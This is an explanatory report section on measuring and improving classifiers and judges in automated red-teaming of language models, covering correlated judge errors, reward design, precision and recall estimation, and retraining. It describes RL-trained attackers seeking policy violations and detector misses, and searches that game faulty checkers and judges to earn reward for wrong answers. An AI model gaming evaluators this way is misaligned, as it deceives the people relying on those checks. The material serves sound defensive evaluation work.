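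The finding that nine judges were worth about two independent votes, which Gupta and Joshi cite, comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli asked nine language models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The main test had 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people, and Kohli took the most common label as correct. The models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the items, and the errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.39. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

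k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

For nine judges, this gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Using models from different developers did not solve the problem of correlated errors, because the three most correlated pairs each contained models from two developers.

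People often disagree about such sentences, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that most annotators didn't choose. But the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, and about two on a separate test of choosing the better of two answers. Neither test asked the judges to label single responses as harmful or harmless, and newer models have replaced several of the nine judges.

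If the two classifiers' errors in the red-teaming example had a correlation of 0.39, the second would keep about 80 of the 200 false flags instead of 4, and precision would fall from 67% to about 10%. The correlation may be lower for errors as rare as 2%, so testers should measure it on their own flags.

Other studies find the same problem to different degrees. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Two judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, though the panel still did better than any of its members. Errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34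 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

A second check should therefore differ from the first in more than wording. A person or a fixed rule is less likely to repeat a language model's mistakes, but could still do so. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were equivalent to four to six independent votes.

### Putting the second verdict into the reward

A check applied after the search corrects the count of failures but doesn't change which inputs the search tried. Suppose a search learns to produce a phrase that the first classifier always flags by mistake, and finishes with 5,000 flags, of which 20 are true. A perfect second check would reduce the count to 20, but the search would already have used most of its attempts producing the phrase, and the check can't recover the failures those attempts might otherwise have found.

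To change the direction of the search, testers have to reward only responses that pass both checks. If errors are independent and the base rate is 0.1%, about 14 in every 1,000 groups of twelve responses would then contain a rewarded response, and about 10 would contain a true positive. With setting A alone, 224 groups would contain a flagged response, but only 11 would contain a true positive. The second check thus removes most of the false positives and few of the true ones, although it leaves nearly all groups without a rewarded response.

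Occasional checks may not be enough. According to Gupta and Joshi, Egashira and colleagues tried replacing their faulty arithmetic checker with a correct one on some training steps. Using the correct checker every tenth step let models that had levelled off improve further, but preventing a complete collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the model kept producing the phrase that triggered the error.

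Once the second classifier's verdict is part of the reward, the search can exploit errors that both classifiers make. Testers then need a further check, preferably by people, with results that the search never receives.

### Checks on the reward in a bank's red teaming

Liu and colleagues at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia studied such checks on an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning. In some of their tests, a language-model judge gives the target's response a compliance score c between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the target followed its policy. The attack receives a reward of 1 − c but counts as a success only if c is below 0.25. For example, an attack with c = 0.6 receives a reward of 0.4 but does not count as a success.

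If the target returns nothing or the judge's output is unreadable, the system sets c to 1, so a technical fault can't earn a reward. It then removes that attack from the training update and records it separately. Suppose one attack in a group of twelve hits a server error and the other eleven each earn 0.4. If the failed attack stayed in the group with a reward of zero, its advantage would be about −1.7, and training would discourage an attack that nobody had measured. Once it is removed, the other eleven have equal rewards, so the group has no effect on the update.

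The bank's study tested two further checks, the first for attacks on a detector of personal information. Each attack must contain a particular value, such as a name or telephone number, and succeeds if the detector misses it. An attack that leaves the value out can look successful because there is nothing to detect. The system already withholds the reward if a direct search of the text doesn't find the value, but this search can miss a value written in an unusual form and so reject a valid attack. Liu and colleagues compared other ways to check for the value, using 800 examples from the attacking model and 1,200 adapted from a public dataset.

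| Method | Valid attacks rejected (own / public) | Invalid attacks accepted (own / public) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-OCR and text matching | 19.0% / 8.3% | 5.0% / 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.5% / 1.7% | 3.0% / 2.2% |
| Jev | 3.0% / 2.0% | 2.5% / 1.5% |

Jev and Opus were about equally accurate. The half-point differences on the bank's own examples were at most four cases each. Jev's median time was 0.18 seconds, compared with 3.6 for Opus, so it is easier to run on every attack.

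The other check is whether the response broke the policy the attack targeted. Liu and colleagues compared several models' verdicts with Opus's recorded verdicts. The miss rates below come directly from the reported recall, and the false-positive rates are calculated from the reported precision, recall and agreement.

| Model | Misses, compared with Opus | False-positive rate, compared with Opus |
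|---|---|---|
| Jev | 33.5% | about 1% |
| Laya, after training on Opus's verdicts | 16.0% | about 5% |
| CLM-8B, untrained for the task | 10.0% | about 57% |
| Laya, before training | 33.5% | about 51% |

These rates measure disagreement with Opus, which also makes mistakes. Liu and colleagues looked for successes where Opus's own explanation suggested it had credited the wrong goal, and one author confirmed 274 false successes of this kind. The bank's scoring instructions already required the judge to reject them, so telling a judge to check itself was not enough. Jev rejected 223 of the 274, or 81%.

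Jev's rejection rate on the 274 needs a comparison, because a model that rejected everything would reject all of them. Jev rejected about a third of all the successes that Opus recorded, which suggests that it can distinguish false successes from real ones to some extent. If 100 of every 1,000 successes that Opus records were credited to the wrong goal, and the same rejection rates applied, Jev would remove about 81 false successes and 254 real ones. Precision would rise from 90% to 97%, but the search would lose 28% of its real successes.

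The true trade-off could be better or worse, because nobody measured how often Opus credits the wrong goal across all attacks. The 274 cases also exclude any errors that Opus's explanation didn't reveal. Liu and colleagues did not train an attacking model with the new version of either check, so the study doesn't show how the new versions would affect the search.

### Estimating precision and correcting the success rate

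Testers can estimate precision by labelling a random sample of flags. Suppose a search of 10,000 candidates produces 2,000 flags, and people read 200 of them and find 60 real failures. The estimated precision is 30%, with a 95% interval from about 24% to 37%. Counting every flag as a success gives a rate of 20% per attempt. The corrected rate is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, with an interval from about 5% to 7%. The corrected rate leaves out harmful responses the classifier missed.

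For large samples, the interval is approximately

precision ± 1.96 × √(precision × (1 − precision) ÷ number of labels)

This formula works badly when precision is very low. The Wilson interval is safer because it allows for small counts. If 4 of 100 labelled flags are real, it runs from about 1.6% to 9.8%.

Both intervals assume that the labelled flags are independent. If the 200 flags come from 20 prompts, with ten flags each and a correlation of 0.5 between the labels for one prompt, they give only about as much information as 36 independent labels. The interval then widens to 18–46%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles a similar problem by resampling whole papers instead of individual comparisons. It also varies the judge's estimated error rates in each of 10,000 repetitions, so the interval includes uncertainty from both the sampling and the error rates. A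 red team could resample whole prompts or goals in the same way.

Counting successful goals is harder than counting successful attempts, because the search may have several flags for one goal. If each flag is false with probability 1 − precision and the errors are independent, multiplying those probabilities gives the chance that all k flags are false. The chance that at least one is true is therefore

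1 − (1 − precision)^k

With a precision of 30%, five flags for the same goal would include at least one true one 83% of the time, if the flags were independent. If precision is instead 60% on half the goals and zero on the others, the average is still 30%, but the chance falls to about 49%. Testers can avoid assuming independence by reading every flag for a random sample of goals.

There is also a correction that doesn't require labels from the search itself. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the fact that the share of flagged responses is the sum of the true and false flags. Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

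true rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction that, unlike multiplying by precision, also accounts for responses the classifier missed. It adds a confidence interval and a way to choose which responses to label so that the interval is narrower.

The estimator is a poor choice when failures are rare, because a small error in the measured false-positive rate then causes a large error in the estimated base rate. Setting A flags 2.09% of the candidates in the example. With the correct false-positive rate of 2.0%, the formula gives the correct base rate of 0.1%. If the testers had measured the false-positive rate as 1.8%, they would get a base rate of 0.33%, and at 2.2% they would get a negative number. Measuring the false-positive rate to within 0.2 percentage points would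 take about 19,000 labelled harmless responses, so it would be much easier to read the 209 flagged candidates.

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to four results on a film dataset, although it had only three labels of the kind needed to estimate the false-positive rate. Three of the four corrected rates were negative.

Precision can change during a search, so one sample at the end isn't enough. A sample of 30 flags from each stage would usually reveal a fall in precision from 70% to 30%. Detecting a fall from 70% to 60% would take about 350 flags from each stage. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both kinds of error on the trained model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

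### Estimating recall

Recall is harder to estimate than precision. At setting A, the example search leaves 9,791 responses unflagged, and one of them is harmful. A random sample of 300 would include it only about 3% of the time.

If the testers found no harmful responses among those 300, they would still know very little about recall. The 95% upper bound on the harmful share of unflagged responses would be about 1%, or 98 responses. With nine confirmed failures among the flagged responses, recall could be anywhere from about 8% to 100%.

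In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) had the same difficulty on a much larger scale. At Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, they built classifiers to detect when a story's next sentence injured a character. They collected 100,033 examples, had at least two people label each one, and found 2,447 with injuries. At the strict settings they had chosen for filtering, each of their four classifiers missed only two or three of these, so they could not tell which had the best recall.

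The reported success rate can't replace a recall audit. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that flagged none of the conversations under review, although people later confirmed 23 defects. When no responses are flagged, correcting the rate with the Rogan–Gladen estimator gives zero or a negative number, whatever the true rate.

Testers can do better by using the classifier's scores to choose which unflagged responses to read. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the missed response is among the 500 with the highest scores below the threshold. The testers could read 240 of those and 60 of the other 9,291. This would give them about a 38% chance of finding the miss, twelve times the chance from reading 300 at random.

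They then have to weight what they find. Each harmful response among the 240 counts as about two (500 ÷ 240), and each among the 60 counts as about 155 (9,291 ÷ 60). Without the weights, the audit would overstate the number of misses near the threshold and understate the number far below it.

The 60 low-scoring responses are still necessary, because a classifier may give its lowest scores to a kind of harm it doesn't recognise. But 60 are too few to rule this out, because even if none is harmful, the upper bound on the harmful share of low-scoring responses is about 5%, or roughly 460 responses. Testers are more likely to find such misses if they choose some responses using a different classifier's scores. If both classifiers miss the same harm, testers have to rely on larger random samples or on known examples of the harm.

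### Searching for the classifier's errors before use

Testers can also look for a classifier's errors before the red-teaming search finds them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) adapts fuzzing, a software-testing method that runs a program on many altered inputs to find bugs. Ray built faulty checkers for mathematical answers, code and structured commands to software tools, along with a stricter version of each. A program then generated responses whose correctness was known and compared the two versions' verdicts.

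The faulty checkers accepted 83% of the wrong mathematical answers, 87% of the wrong commands and 56% of the wrong programs. The strict ones accepted none of these. Ray had planted the faults, so we can learn little from these rates about how common such faults are in real checkers.

Searches easily found wrong answers that the faulty checkers rewarded. Under the faulty mathematics checker, one simple search reached an average reward of 0.97 when only 15% of its answers were correct. Under the strict checker, the average reward was 0.76 and 76% of the answers were correct. In another test, random attempts from a fixed set of templates found a rewarded wrong answer within four tries in all 100 trials for both mathematics and commands. The set contained many such answers, so a real search would probably take longer.

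Adding checks one at a time showed which ones reduced the mathematics checker's errors. Requiring a clearly marked final answer lowered its false-positive rate from 83% to 23%. Adding a check for contradictory answers made no further difference, and reading numbers more strictly then removed the remaining errors.

Ray also tested existing tools. The mathematics checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 answers that the strict rules counted as wrong. A checker built on the SymPy library accepted none of them, but it could read only 76% of responses, compared with 90% for math-verify. A third tool rejected all 80 faulty commands because it couldn't read any of them. Testers should count unreadable responses separately, or a checker that doesn't work will appear to have no false positives.

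None of Ray's tests involved a safety classifier, and harm is harder to define than a correct sum. The same approach should still work with responses that people have already labelled. Testers could change the style, length or format of a harmless response without making it harmful, and see whether the classifier starts to flag it. They could make similar changes to harmful responses to look for misses. People would have to check some of the altered responses, because a change could add or remove harm.

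### Retraining the classifier on what the search finds

Testers can add the errors they find to a classifier's training data. Ziegler and colleagues tried this at Redwood in 2022. Contractors rewrote story passages until the classifier gave a low score to a version that still contained an injury. The researchers added these misses and automatic paraphrases of some of them to the training data, then trained new classifiers. Some contractors had a tool that showed which words affected the score most and suggested replacements.

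The contractors then took about twice as long to find a new miss. The average time rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The classifier's performance on ordinary examples stayed about the same.

A few months later, Ziegler (2022) wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the original announcement had been too positive. Retraining had not reduced the miss rate on randomly sampled text, and one of the researchers took only about 40 minutes to find an obvious, severe injury that the classifier scored as almost certainly harmless. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising signs of the contractors' methods, without getting better at recognising injuries. He recommended retraining after many small batches, so that contractors could not keep using one method, and concentrating on the most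 severe misses. The classifiers were small, and Ziegler thought mistakes in training might also explain the result.

Later work on false positives similarly found exploitable errors in the retrained judge that had prevented all eight collapses in the mathematics experiments by Li and colleagues. Gupta and Joshi report that a new search found short strings that made the retrained judges accept 8.75% to 31% of wrong answers.

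In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a search to repair both a target model and the reward model that trains it. An attacking model writes a prompt, a harmful response and a safe response. The target answers the prompt, and a judge rates its answer from 0 (safe) to 5. Separately, the reward model scores the two prepared responses, which shows whether it scores the safe one higher. The researchers first retrained the reward model on the cases it had scored wrongly. They then trained the target with the repaired reward model, using prompts that had drawn harmful answers.

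The table shows the share of safe responses to two sets of harmful requests and the share of harmless requests that the target refused.

| Training | StrongREJECT | HarmBench | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 79% | 75% | 7% |
| Both models trained on 10,800 general safety examples | 94% | 88% | 9% |
| Only the target repaired, with ARES data | 94% | 86% | 9% |
| Both models repaired, with ARES data | 97% | 95% | 10% |

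Repairing both the reward model and the target, rather than the target alone, raised the HarmBench result by nine points. The target-only version used 3,000 prompts and the full version 4,000, but the full version had already reached 91% with 2,000, so the extra data doesn't explain the whole difference.

A second search of the repaired system found failures in 4.3% of attempts, down from 63.5%. This large improvement doesn't show that the judge guiding the search became more reliable, because Liang and colleagues never retrained it. If it missed some kind of harm in the first search, it would probably miss it again in the second, and the 4.3% would leave out those failures. They acknowledge that the judge's blind spots limit what their method can find. They checked its verdicts on 100 responses, and three people agreed with every one it had labeled safe. Even if the judge had labeled all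 100 safe, up to 3% of its safe verdicts could still be wrong.

Retraining can also introduce new errors. Suppose a search has learned to produce harmless fiction that the classifier flags, and the testers add 200 of these stories to the training data as harmless examples. The classifier may learn that fiction is harmless and miss real instructions presented as a story. Including harmful stories in the same batch would make that less likely. Training only on misses risks the opposite error, flagging more harmless text. A similar problem appeared in the target when Liang and colleagues left out the data meant to prevent excessive refusals, and its wrong refusals rose from 10% to 19%.

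After each round of retraining, testers should measure both error rates on labelled responses never used for training, including ordinary responses, earlier errors and new ones from the current search. Improvement only on the earlier errors would suggest that the classifier has learned to recognise one search's methods, as Ziegler suspected at Redwood. Testers also need to rescore any stored prompts before the search continues, as they do after changing the threshold.
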